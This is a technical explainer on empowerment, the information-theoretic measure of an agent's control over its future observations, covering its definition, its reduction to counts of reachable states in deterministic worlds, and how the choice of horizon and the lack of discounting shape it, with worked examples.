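# Empowerment as an objective: how the choice of horizon and the lack of discounting affect it

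## What is empowerment, and why would anyone maximise it?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions could influence what the agent later observes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 in two papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, as a motivation for agents with no task. Other researchers later proposed it as an objective for machines that help people, reasoning that a good helper expands what the person can do.

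Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction to the field also titled *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by comparing how their whole life would go with and without it. People also prefer being rich to poor, healthy to sick and free to imprisoned without first settling what they would do with the advantage. Salge and colleagues think these preferences share an element of preparedness. Other things being equal, it is better to be where one's actions can make the most difference.

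An agent's control can be measured by counting the effects it can reliably produce and tell apart. Counting its available moves is simpler, and Othello players use that count, which they call mobility, as a good rule of thumb. It doesn't work in general, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent with a hundred actions has no control if they all look the same to it afterwards, while an agent that can reliably force the world into two states it can tell apart has "two futures to choose from". Information theory already had a quantity for measuring this kind of control.

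### States, actions and bits

The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the world is in one of a set of states and the agent picks an action at each step. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For instance, if a lamp has a worn switch, pressing "on" in a dark room might light it with probability 0.9. If the model has rewards, the agent usually multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now.

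Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

If someone sets a switch to "on" or "off" at random and the lamp always matches it, the switch and lamp share 1 bit of information. If the wire is cut, they share none. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) interprets the two terms of mutual information as variety and control. The first is large when many outcomes occur, and the second is small when the input determines which one occurs.

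Channel capacity is the maximum mutual information between a channel's input and output, over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

If someone leaves a perfect switch on for nine evenings out of ten, it transmits only 0.47 bits per evening, but its capacity is still 1 bit. If the lamp does the opposite of the switch's setting one time in ten, the capacity falls to 0.53 bits, which is the most that any way of using the switch can transmit. Capacity depends only on the wiring, while mutual information also depends on how the person uses the switch.

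### The definition

Empowerment treats the world as a channel of this kind. The agent's actions go in and its later observation comes out. For a single step from state s, the formula is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

and for a sequence of n actions it is

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | S₀ = s)

The second line is n-step empowerment, the original form of the measure. The horizon n is the number of steps between the first action counted and the state observed at the end. Klyubin and colleagues used the agent's sensor reading as the channel's output instead of the state, but the two are equivalent for an agent that sees the whole state.

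Empowerment reflects how many distinct states the agent can reliably steer the world into by the end of the horizon (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026). Perfect control over N distinguishable states gives log₂ N bits, and in a deterministic world N is the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For example, an agent in the middle of a small grid, with four moves that each land it in a different cell, has a one-step empowerment of 2 bits. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one.

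Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never detect the effect, directly or indirectly, that control adds nothing to your empowerment. A drawback is that empowerment also depends on how finely the agent's sensor distinguishes outcomes. With continuous actions and observations and no noise, empowerment may be infinite, so whoever computes it has to choose a resolution.

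Empowerment also depends on the state, and on whether the agent knows it. Suppose half the rooms in a house have their switches wired upside down. An agent that can tell which kind of room it is in has one bit of control over the lamp, while an agent that can't has zero. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, tried something similar on a Sony AIBO robot dog. The robot tilted its head at random and read a distance sensor, while the experimenters occasionally put a book in front of it. They then searched for the two-state memory that most increased the robot's empowerment. The memory they found matched the presence or absence of the book well, although nothing in the search referred to books.

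Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. A wine merchant and someone who never drinks score the same if each has a corkscrew and their situations are otherwise alike. In the 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues describe this as taking away the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. The action distribution that attains the maximum doesn't predict the agent's behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls it a device for scoring the state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) notes that an agent therefore cannot maximise the empowerment of a state by behaving differently there. "Maximising empowerment" means going to states where it is high.

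### Open and closed loop

The n-step formula is open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to all n actions at the start and doesn't adjust them as it goes. In a closed-loop form, later actions can depend on what the agent observes along the way.

Observing partway through a sequence of actions can raise an agent's empowerment. Suppose a lift takes a visitor to the left or right landing with equal probability, whatever button she presses. Each landing has a red door and a blue door. On the left landing, red leads to the garden and blue to the street, and on the right landing they are swapped. If she chooses a colour in the lobby, she reaches the garden half the time whichever colour she picks, so her two-step open-loop empowerment is zero. If she looks around before choosing a door, she can reach either place every time, so her two-step closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

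Philippe Capdepuy worked out a closed-loop version around 2010, using a quantity called directed information:

I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the information that the actions so far carry about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations gave. The capacity is the maximum of this sum over all policies that may react to observations. Abel and colleagues prefer this form because it is more general. But it changes the original form in two ways at once, by letting the agent respond to feedback and by counting the whole series of observations instead of only the last one.

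Most work has stayed with the open-loop form, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still starts from open-loop actions and a single future state. This form is much easier to compute because each action sequence can be treated as a single action. Salge and colleagues also guessed in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios. In a deterministic world, feedback adds nothing to the agent's control because the agent can predict everything it will observe. But the guess looks doubtful in very noisy environments. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) report that a feedback-aware version is more robust when there is noise.

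### From a score to behaviour

So far empowerment is only a number attached to each state. The simplest way to act on it is greedily, by computing the empowerment of each state one step away and moving to the state where it is highest.

In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues did this with a standard problem from control theory, a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The controller could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. They computed 10-step empowerment from the pushes to the pole's final angle, sorted into 101 bins, and at every step the controller chose the push that led to higher empowerment. It balanced the pole without being given that task. A pole that leans too far will fall whatever the controller does, so its empowerment is zero, while a pole near the vertical can still end up in many positions. Some states in which the pole leans but is swinging back score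 about 0.07 bits higher than the upright position, but the controller cannot reach them with its own pushes.

This took a lot of computation. Scoring one state meant running 1,024 action sequences from 625 slightly different starting points, and it required a model of the cart good enough to run them on. The amount of computation also affects the choice of horizon. For an agent in an arena with several rooms, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) used a horizon of five steps, which was long enough for the agent to take other rooms into account and short enough to compute.

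An agent can also plan further ahead and add up the scores of all the states it expects to visit:

J = E₍expected₎ [ Σₜ γᵗ Eₙ(sₜ) ]

Here the sum runs over the agent's future path, and the outer bracket averages over the paths that might occur. The planning discount γ is the factor by which the agent weights later rewards when it adds up empowerment over the states it visits. Belikov sets out a reward of this kind, in which each term is on average at most the one-step empowerment of the current state.

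The horizon and the planning discount are separate settings. The horizon n is part of the score and sets how many steps ahead a state's options are counted. The planning discount γ is applied to the scores themselves and sets how much the agent values those it will collect later. Suppose n is 2 and an agent is three steps from a door that leads to a large room. The door adds nothing to the score of the agent's current state, whatever the value of γ. An agent with γ close to 1 may still walk to the door because it expects higher scores on the other side, while an agent with γ close to 0 won't.

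The pole-balancing controller had no planning discount. It looked one step ahead to choose its push, then scored the resulting state by its empowerment over the next ten steps. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl et al., 2018) explicitly separates these two horizons, with an agent that chooses a sequence of actions of one length to maximise empowerment over a horizon of another. Adding a planning discount does not discount anything within the empowerment score. With n = 10, a state the agent could be in at step ten counts in full, however heavily the agent discounts future scores.

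### Three hypotheses

Klyubin and colleagues argued that natural selection cannot have tested a response to every situation, because one wrong action can kill an animal and populations are tiny compared with the number of possible behaviours. They suggested that organisms might have a general-purpose sense of which situations are good. The signs of a good situation they considered, such as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account, are very different but all bring more options. They summarised the resulting rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

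Salge and colleagues later grouped the claims about empowerment into three hypotheses and said the evidence was not conclusive for any of them.

The behavioural hypothesis is that organisms without a specific goal act as if they were maximising their empowerment. Salge and colleagues do not suggest that animals compute channel capacities. In the 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues thought it more likely that evolution had condensed something of the kind into drives such as hunger and pain avoidance. Some support comes from Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites. According to that work, people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or none, and can suffer mentally when they cannot get out. Empowerment is near zero in both kinds of situation. But many other accounts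 of motivation would also predict that people dislike being helpless.

According to the evolutionary hypothesis, adaptation increases an organism's empowerment by fitting its senses to the actions it can take. Eyes, for example, are of no use to a creature in permanent darkness unless it can also make light. Klyubin and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre and evolved sensor layouts for high 4-step empowerment. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best layouts were compact blobs, which registered the agent's displacement from the source. From 12 cells outwards, they were arcs, which registered only the direction of that displacement. Because empowerment was the fitness function, the experiment shows that selection for empowerment yields sensible sensors, but it does not show whether natural selection favours empowerment. Salge and colleagues propose a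 better test, breeding agents for something else and checking whether their empowerment rises.

The AI hypothesis, which matters most for what follows, holds that empowerment gives artificial agents a task-independent motivation that helps with a wide range of tasks. Klyubin and colleagues raise the counterexample of someone who wants the pole to fall to the right. An empowerment maximiser will never bring that about, because few options remain once the pole has fallen. But it is easy to drop an upright pole to the right and hard to get it upright again, so a state of high empowerment is a good guess at where to wait while the goal is still unknown. Maximising empowerment is the wrong method once the goal is known and lies in a state with few options.

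An assistant is often in that position, because it does not know what the person it serves will want. It was therefore natural to have a machine maximise somebody else's empowerment instead of its own. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace the history of this idea. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton used a combination of a player's and a companion's empowerment to control a computer-game character. A year later, Salge and Polani proposed three empowerment rules as a stand-in for Asimov's laws of robotics, one of which was to keep the human's empowerment high. Du and colleagues built an assistant on the idea in 2020, using a substitute for the channel capacity that took less computation, and Myers and colleagues scaled it up in 2024 without inferring what the human wanted.

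Critics have three objections to the measure itself. The first is that the horizon is arbitrary. Klyubin and colleagues called it the "main free variable" of their model. In their example, a chase uses up a predator's time and energy, so it lowers the predator's empowerment over a short horizon but raises it over a horizon long enough to include the benefits of the meal. The second objection is that the measure has no discounting. It counts everything at step n fully and ignores all other steps, which is odd for an agent that cares about the future a little less with each step. The third is that in a deterministic world empowerment amounts to a count of reachable states, regardless of how valuable those states are or what the agent can do on the way to them. All three objections apply equally when a machine maximises a person's empowerment.

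## Why does empowerment become a count of reachable states in a deterministic world?

The objection about counting is correct as mathematics, and the proof takes only a few lines. Begin with n-step empowerment from a starting state s and write the mutual information as a difference of two entropies:

Eₙ(s) = max [ H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ) ]

In a deterministic world, the starting state and the n actions determine the final state. Knowing them leaves no uncertainty about it, so the second term is zero however the agent chooses its actions, and only the entropy of the final state is left to maximise.

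The reachable set Rₙ(s) contains the states the agent can be in after exactly n steps, over all action sequences. A variable with N possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ N bits, and it has that much only when all N values are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each reachable state, dropping the rest, and choosing at random among the sequences it picked. Therefore

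Eₙ(s) = log₂ |Rₙ(s)|

Salge and colleagues derive the result in this way, and Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, include a similar proof.

Empowerment counts each reachable state once, however many action sequences lead to it. For example, suppose an agent on a line can step left, step right or stay put, and it acts twice. It has nine action sequences but only five possible final positions. Three of the sequences return it to where it started, while only one takes it two places to the left. If it chose uniformly at random among all nine, the final position would have an entropy of 2.20 bits. Choosing uniformly among five sequences, one per position, raises the entropy to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

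### Cells in a maze

Klyubin and colleagues used this shortcut in one of their 2005 papers. Their agent moves on a square grid, senses its own position, and has five actions: it can step in any of four directions or stay put. On an infinite open grid, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which is 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five. Its five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. There are 3,125 five-step action sequences, but nearly all of them end in a cell that another sequence also reaches.

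Because the agent can stay still, it can finish on any cell up to five steps away. If it had to move at every step, it would alternate between black and white cells, as on a chessboard, and could finish on only 36 cells after five steps.

In a 10-by-10 maze, where walls block some of the agent's moves, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. This means that the agent could reach about 11 cells from the worst position and about 46 from the best. An agent in the corner of an empty 10-by-10 room could reach 21. Because empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, reaching four times as many adds only about 2 bits.

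### What the agent can sense

The count includes the reachable states that the agent can tell apart. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by placing a box on the open grid and computing five-step empowerment around it in four versions of the world.

| | The box cannot move | The agent can push the box |
|---|---|---|
| The agent senses only its own position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits (58 to 61 outcomes) | 5.93 bits everywhere (61 outcomes) |
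| The agent also senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits (58 to 61 outcomes) | 5.93 to 7.79 bits (61 to about 221 outcomes) |

An immovable box blocks some of the agent's moves, so empowerment is slightly lower beside it. Seeing the box makes no difference, because the agent can't move it. A pushable box never blocks the agent, so if the agent can't see the box, its empowerment is the same as on an empty grid. If the agent can see the box, each combination of its own position and the box's position is a separate outcome, and empowerment is highest near the box. The two pushable versions differ only in the agent's sensor, but that difference changes where an empowerment maximiser would go.

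How finely to distinguish outcomes is often a choice. In their other 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The results differ for someone who feels which hand moved, but not for someone who only looks at the page. Salge and colleagues consider the extreme case of an agent that senses every action it takes. On the grid, all 3,125 sequences would then count as different outcomes, and every cell would have an empowerment of 11.6 bits.

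### When actions can fail

The count is exact only if every action sequence has only one possible outcome. The lamp does the opposite of its switch's setting one time in ten, so knowing the setting leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the lamp is on. This reduces the capacity from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. Counting possible outcomes would give 1 bit at any error rate, including 50%, where the switch gives no control over the lamp.

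Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of successor states, which is about 1.44 in the example above. The effective number can be much further below the actual count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random states with eight actions and five outcomes, in which any action could lead to any outcome. Counting outcomes would give each state 2.32 bits, but their average empowerment was 0.585 bits.

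Determinism doesn't guarantee control either. As *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) notes, all the actions may lead to the same state, or the agent may not know which actions to use because it doesn't know which state it is in, as in the house with the upside-down switches.

### How to compute it with noise

With noise, someone has to search for the best distribution over action sequences. The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which two information theorists published separately in 1972. It starts by giving every sequence the same probability. For each sequence a, it then computes how far that sequence's outcomes differ from the agent's outcomes overall:

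d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ]

where p(s′) is the chance of ending in s′ under the current distribution. Next it multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeats. Sequences with distinctive outcomes gain probability, while redundant ones lose it. The average of d(a) is the current estimate of empowerment, and the algorithm stops when the estimate barely changes.

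Jung and colleagues give an example that shows why the search is needed. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it chooses uniformly at random, the mutual information between actions and outcomes is only 0.08 bits, although the agent can reach two states. One round of the algorithm multiplies the probability of the last action by 100 and the others by about 1.01. After rescaling, the last action has a probability of one half and the other 99 share the rest, which gives an empowerment of 1 bit. In any deterministic world, one round is enough because it makes all the reachable states equally likely.

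The algorithm usually needs more rounds in noisy worlds. For example, suppose a worn switch's "on" setting works nine times in ten and its "off" setting always works. The best distribution uses "on" about 46% of the time, which gives 0.763 bits of information, compared with 0.758 when both settings are used equally. The problem is concave, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out, so the search can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. The difficulty is the problem's size, since the number of action sequences is the number of actions to the power n and the algorithm has to solve each state separately.

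### Continuous worlds

In a continuous world without noise, empowerment can be infinite, and infinite values don't help in choosing between states. A simulation with a finite list of actions has a related problem. Jung and colleagues note that each action sequence will usually end in a different place, even if the difference is only in the tenth decimal. Every state then gets the maximum score, the logarithm of the number of sequences.

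To fix this, they add a little random noise to the outcomes, which they interpret as the limited precision of real sensors and motors. Outcomes that lie closer together than the noise then can't be told apart. Daubt and Redder (2026) show in *C-STEP* that if the noise is small and the same everywhere, it contributes the same conditional entropy to every state and so doesn't affect comparisons between them. Those comparisons then depend only on the entropy of the final state, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to end up anywhere in the region it can reach. Empowerment becomes the logarithm of that region's volume, so volume takes the place of the number of reachable states.

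Dividing the space into bins is simpler but can create false differences between positions. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the experimenter rounds its position to whole numbers. The agent seems to have a choice between 1 and 2 when it is at 1.5 but no choice when it is at 1.0, even though the line is the same everywhere.

### What the count leaves out

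A count gives every reachable state the same weight, whatever its value to the agent or anyone else. A room with a meal in it adds as much as an empty room, and control over things nobody cares about raises the count just as much as control over things that matter to people.

Effort also doesn't affect the count. In the maze, a cell five steps away adds as much to the count as the cell the agent is standing on. Klyubin and colleagues treat actions as one action if they have the same effect, unless someone adds further criteria such as effort, and the formula has no term for effort.

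The count of reachable states includes dead ends. Jung and colleagues describe a small world with a state that the agent can never leave. From a neighbouring state, the agent can either enter it or stay out. Lengthening the horizon from one step to five makes nearly all possible action sequences end in the dead state, but the neighbouring state's empowerment stays at 1 bit because being trapped is one of its two distinguishable outcomes.

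An agent that moves to whichever state scores highest has some protection from dying, since the dead state has an empowerment of zero. But a corridor with doors onto ten pits scores the same as a corridor with doors onto ten rooms if the horizon ends as the agent goes through the door. Daubt and Redder avoid this by leaving out every path that ends in a collision. They multiplied an ordinary navigation reward by the resulting score and trained a simulated drone on the product. On 100 test maps, the most cautious version succeeded 99% of the time, against 82% for a drone trained on the navigation reward alone, and took about a second longer to clear the obstacle. This works because the designers specified which outcomes were bad, which the original measure doesn't require.

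### Is it sensible to count options?

Keeping options open is a useful heuristic in many games and puzzles, and Jung and colleagues present empowerment as an extension of it to worlds that involve chance. They give the example of a goalkeeper who faces a penalty from an unknown player and stands in the middle of the goal because every part of it is within reach from there. They also computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. Empowerment rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, near the destination, although nobody had specified a reward for carrying passengers. Picking up and dropping off work only in those places, so the taxi has more possible outcomes there.

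Counting reachable states also makes sense if the agent will learn what each state is worth only later, and until then each state's worth is an independent draw from the same distribution. The more states it can reach, the better the best of them is likely to be. If worth is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of N states is worth N/(N + 1) on average, which is 0.92 for the worst position in the maze and 0.98 for the best. So the count ranks the positions correctly, but their expected worth varies much less than the count does.

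*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly conjectures that a state's POWER is at least some function of the number of states reachable from it in exactly t steps, since the agent can go to the best of them. Alexander Turner and co-authors defined POWER as the average optimal value attainable from a state over a distribution of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues proved that, for most distributions of rewards, one state has at least as much power as another if the first state's possible futures include a copy of all the second's, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains. A larger count of reachable cells doesn't guarantee this, because the futures from a state with 61 reachable cells need not include a copy of all the futures from a state with 46.

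Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of empowerment in which the agent can react as it goes and the end point is random. If the rewards of different states are independent and equally variable, an agent that picks its best skill after learning the rewards can expect a return of at least about half its empowerment, measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). This is only a minimum, so a state with more empowerment isn't necessarily better. In one of their examples, a state with two reliable outcomes has more empowerment than a state with three less reliable ones, but the second allows better returns on average. If the rewards depend mostly on a few particular states, empowerment can be as large as you like while the agent gains almost nothing from it.

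Counting reachable states is harmless when the agent has no idea what it will want and can sense differences that might matter, as in a maze where the goal could be any cell. It becomes a problem when some outcomes are known to be much better than others, or when most of the distinctions the agent can sense are trivial. The problem remains in a noisy world, where capacity also depends on how reliably the agent can bring about each outcome, but still not on what the outcomes are worth.

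## What happens when the horizon is too short, too long or unlimited?

An agent with more time can usually reach more states, so empowerment tends to rise with the horizon n. It rises faster in some places than in others, so the best state at one horizon may not be the best at another. Klyubin and colleagues mapped their 10-by-10 maze at four horizons:

| Horizon | Lowest score | Highest score | Reachable cells |
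|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bits | 2.32 bits | 2 to 5 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits | 3.70 bits | 3 to 13 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits | 5.52 bits | 11 to 46 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits | 6.41 bits | about 23 to 85 |

With a horizon of one step, only the walls that touch the agent's cell affect its score. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a small room can then score the same as one in an open field. An agent in the middle of a sealed 3-by-3 room can stay put or step in any of four directions, which gives 2.32 bits, the same as on an infinite grid. With two steps, the enclosed agent can reach 9 cells and the agent on the infinite grid can reach 13. With ten steps, the enclosed agent can still reach 9, while the other can reach 221.

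Objects beyond the horizon don't affect empowerment either. The pushable box raises five-step empowerment only when the agent is within five cells of it. Further out, every cell has the same empowerment, so an agent that moves greedily to the best neighbouring cell has no reason to approach the box.

Tools can be undervalued even when they are inside the horizon. Suppose a key lies six steps from the agent, and the door it opens is four steps beyond the key. With a horizon of five steps, the key adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. With a horizon of six to ten, it adds a little, because the agent can end up with or without the key, but a pebble in the same place would add just as much. The room behind the door adds to empowerment only when the horizon is at least eleven steps.

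*Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) notes that n-step empowerment also fails to detect dead ends at the edge of the horizon. A longer horizon would distinguish the corridor with ten pits from the corridor with ten rooms, because an agent can keep moving after entering a room but not a pit.

A short horizon is sometimes right. A goalkeeper facing a penalty has less than a second to act, so what he could reach in a minute is irrelevant. The choice of n is arbitrary only when the situation gives no indication of how long the agent will have.

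### Does a local count reflect the whole world?

The choice of horizon would matter less if the number of nearby states were a good guide to an agent's position in the world as a whole. Klyubin and colleagues found some evidence that it is. In the maze, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a low average distance to all other cells.

In 2008, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *On Preferred States of Agents*, tested the idea on much larger worlds. They compared empowerment with closeness centrality, a standard measure from graph theory:

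C(s) = 1 / Σ d(s, u)

Here d(s, u) is the number of steps on the shortest path from s to u, and the sum runs over all other states u. A state is central if the others are close to it on average.

Their first world was the grid with the pushable box. They put the agent on top of the box, followed every possible path of 30 actions, and obtained a graph of 419,121 states. Three-, five- and seven-step empowerment were constant when the box was out of reach. When it was within reach, empowerment rose closely with centrality. The second world was a random network of 400,000 nodes, in which a few nodes had very many links and most had few. Among the more central nodes, even two-step empowerment was strongly correlated with centrality, and three-step empowerment more so.

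The first result calls for some caution because the world was infinite and the researchers had to cut it off. They kept only states within 30 steps of a start on top of the box, which might by itself make states near the box look central. Anthony later repeated the experiment from two other starting positions and found the same pattern, so the cut-off probably doesn't explain the correlation.

The two measures are related by a simple identity. Let Bₙ(s) be the set of states within n steps of s, and |S| the number of states in the world. If every state can reach every other, then

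Σ d(s, u) = Σ ( |S| − |Bₙ(s)| )

where the right-hand sum runs over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A state four steps away is missing from B₀, B₁, B₂ and B₃, so it adds 4 to both sides. Centrality therefore depends on the counts at all horizons, while the empowerment of an agent that can wait is the logarithm of the count at just one. The two agree if states with a large count at one horizon also tend to have a large count at the others. That is likely in a world that is much the same everywhere, but it isn't guaranteed.

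For a case where they disagree, take two 5-by-5 rooms with a straight corridor of nine cells between them, joining the middles of their facing walls. The agent can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put. The middle of the corridor is more central, at an average of 7.4 steps from the other cells, against 8.7 for the middle of a room. Which of the two has more empowerment depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | Middle of a room | Middle of the corridor |
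|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 13 cells (3.70 bits) | 5 cells (2.32 bits) |
| 5 steps | 28 cells (4.81 bits) | 11 cells (3.46 bits) |
| 8 steps | 31 cells (4.95 bits) | 37 cells (5.21 bits) |
| 11 steps | 34 cells (5.09 bits) | 59 cells (5.88 bits) |
| 22 steps | 59 cells (5.88 bits) | 59 cells (5.88 bits) |

An agent that looks up to seven steps ahead prefers the room, and one that looks eight to seventeen steps ahead prefers the corridor.

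Anthony describes a similar failure in a grid with dozens of evenly spaced boxes. The most central position is in the middle of them all, but with a short horizon many positions are equally good, each next to a single box. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had even partially characterised the worlds in which the correlation holds.

Ji and colleagues have since proved that states with high empowerment are central. But their version of empowerment uses a random end point instead of a fixed horizon n, and they define centrality using distances between probability distributions over future states. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a small fixed n is safe.

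### When every state is within reach

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. The two cells furthest apart in the two-room world are 22 steps from each other. With a horizon of 22 or more, the agent can reach any cell from any other and wait there until the horizon ends, so every cell scores log₂ 59.

The same happens in any deterministic world where the agent can wait and can get from every state to every other. Once n is at least the length of the longest shortest path, the reachable set is the whole world, and

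Eₙ(s) = log₂ |S| for every state s

In a maze with 100 cells, empowerment is then 6.64 bits in every cell. The empowerment landscape, which maps each state to its empowerment, is therefore flat, so an agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to prefer any state to another.

Empowerment is already nearly the same in every state when the horizon is long but still finite. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) reports a mostly uniform map of 32-step empowerment in a grid world, and for that reason proposes a discounted sum over many horizons instead. Anthony and colleagues found that almost all nodes in a random network scored the same at long horizons. Anthony calls this "boredom", and he calls the effect of too short a horizon "blindness".

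Salge and colleagues call the problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". In their account, gods who know everything and can do anything find no structure in the world and have to act through humans of limited power, as at Troy. The empowerment landscape is also flat for an agent with unlimited sensing, which senses every action it takes.

Both cases follow from two upper limits on empowerment. The agent can't transmit more information than its choice of actions contains, or more than its observations can hold:

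Eₙ(s) ≤ min( n log₂ |A|, log₂ |O| )

Here |A| is the number of actions and |O| is the number of possible observations. The landscape is flat whenever all states reach the same limit. A very long horizon makes the second limit bind, and a very detailed sensor makes the first one bind. A very crude sensor can also flatten the landscape. If the agent can only sense whether a lamp is on, every state from which it controls the lamp scores exactly 1 bit.

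It is debatable whether a flat landscape is a mistake. If the agent has unlimited time and doesn't mind waiting, it loses nothing by starting in the corner of a maze, because it can still go anywhere. The corner is worse only because other states take longer to reach from there. The count doesn't reflect this because it gives near and distant states the same weight. So the flat landscape is largely a consequence of the lack of discounting.

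### Steps that the agent can't undo

In most worlds some steps are irreversible, so empowerment differs between states even at long horizons. But at those horizons, the agent can never increase its empowerment.

Suppose again that the world is finite and deterministic and that the agent can wait. Let R(s) be the set of all states it can ever reach from s. For a long enough horizon, the reachable set is R(s), so the score is log₂ |R(s)|. Now let the agent move from s to s′. Whatever it can reach from s′, it could also have reached from s by going through s′. Therefore

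R(s′) ⊆ R(s), and so Eₙ(s′) ≤ Eₙ(s)

The scores are equal if the agent can return from s′ to s, because it can then still reach everything it could reach before. If it can't return, it has lost access to at least s, so the score falls. Long-horizon empowerment therefore stays the same or falls along any path.

With shorter horizons the score can rise, but only to a limited extent. Everything the agent can reach from s′ in n steps, it can reach from s in n + 1 steps, so

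Eₙ(s′) ≤ Eₙ₊₁(s)

A move can raise the score only by bringing in states that were one step beyond the horizon. A greedy agent therefore has gains to follow only if its horizon is too short to include every reachable state. For example, an agent with a horizon of five steps gains by walking up to a box, while an agent with a very long horizon doesn't.

A long horizon makes empowerment an awkward measure of preparedness. Salge and colleagues introduced empowerment with the idea that owning a corkscrew is better than not owning one. But at a long horizon, someone who owns a corkscrew scores no higher than someone who could buy one. If the shop doesn't accept returns, buying the corkscrew lowers the score.

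Suppose a traveller on a station platform has one coin, which buys a one-way ticket north or south. Each line leads to a town with ten places to visit, and there is no way back. With the coin in hand, she can reach 23 states: the platform with the coin, the platform with either ticket, and the twenty places. Her empowerment is therefore 4.52 bits. Once she buys the northern ticket, she can reach 11 states, or 3.46 bits, and once she arrives, 10 states, or 3.32 bits. If she maximises long-horizon empowerment, she stays on the platform with her coin forever.

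The penalty for irreversible steps can usefully discourage an agent from smashing a vase or burning down a bridge, since the agent would lose all the states in which the vase or bridge was intact. But the penalty also applies to cooking a meal or posting a letter, and its size depends on how many states the agent loses, whether or not anyone wanted them.

The argument covers only the agent's own moves. If somebody else unlocks a door the agent couldn't open, the agent's reachable set grows and its long-horizon empowerment rises. A machine can therefore raise a person's empowerment at any horizon, provided it gives her something she couldn't have obtained herself.

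### Does the score settle down as the horizon grows?

Letting the horizon n go to infinity would remove the arbitrary choice of n, but the limit may not exist. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes the objections about the horizon and discounting. It gives an example in which a state's score depends on whether n is even or odd, however large n is. Its other counterexample concerns control over the states along the way, a problem that changing n doesn't solve.

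A small version of the parity example has three states, a harbour and two islands. A ferry sails from the harbour to whichever island the captain chooses and must return the next day. Starting from the harbour, it can be in two places after one day, only one after two days, and two again after three. As the horizon grows, the harbour's empowerment is therefore 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. An island's empowerment is 0, 1, 0, 1, because the ferry must first go back to the harbour. The harbour is better at every odd horizon and the islands are better at every even one.

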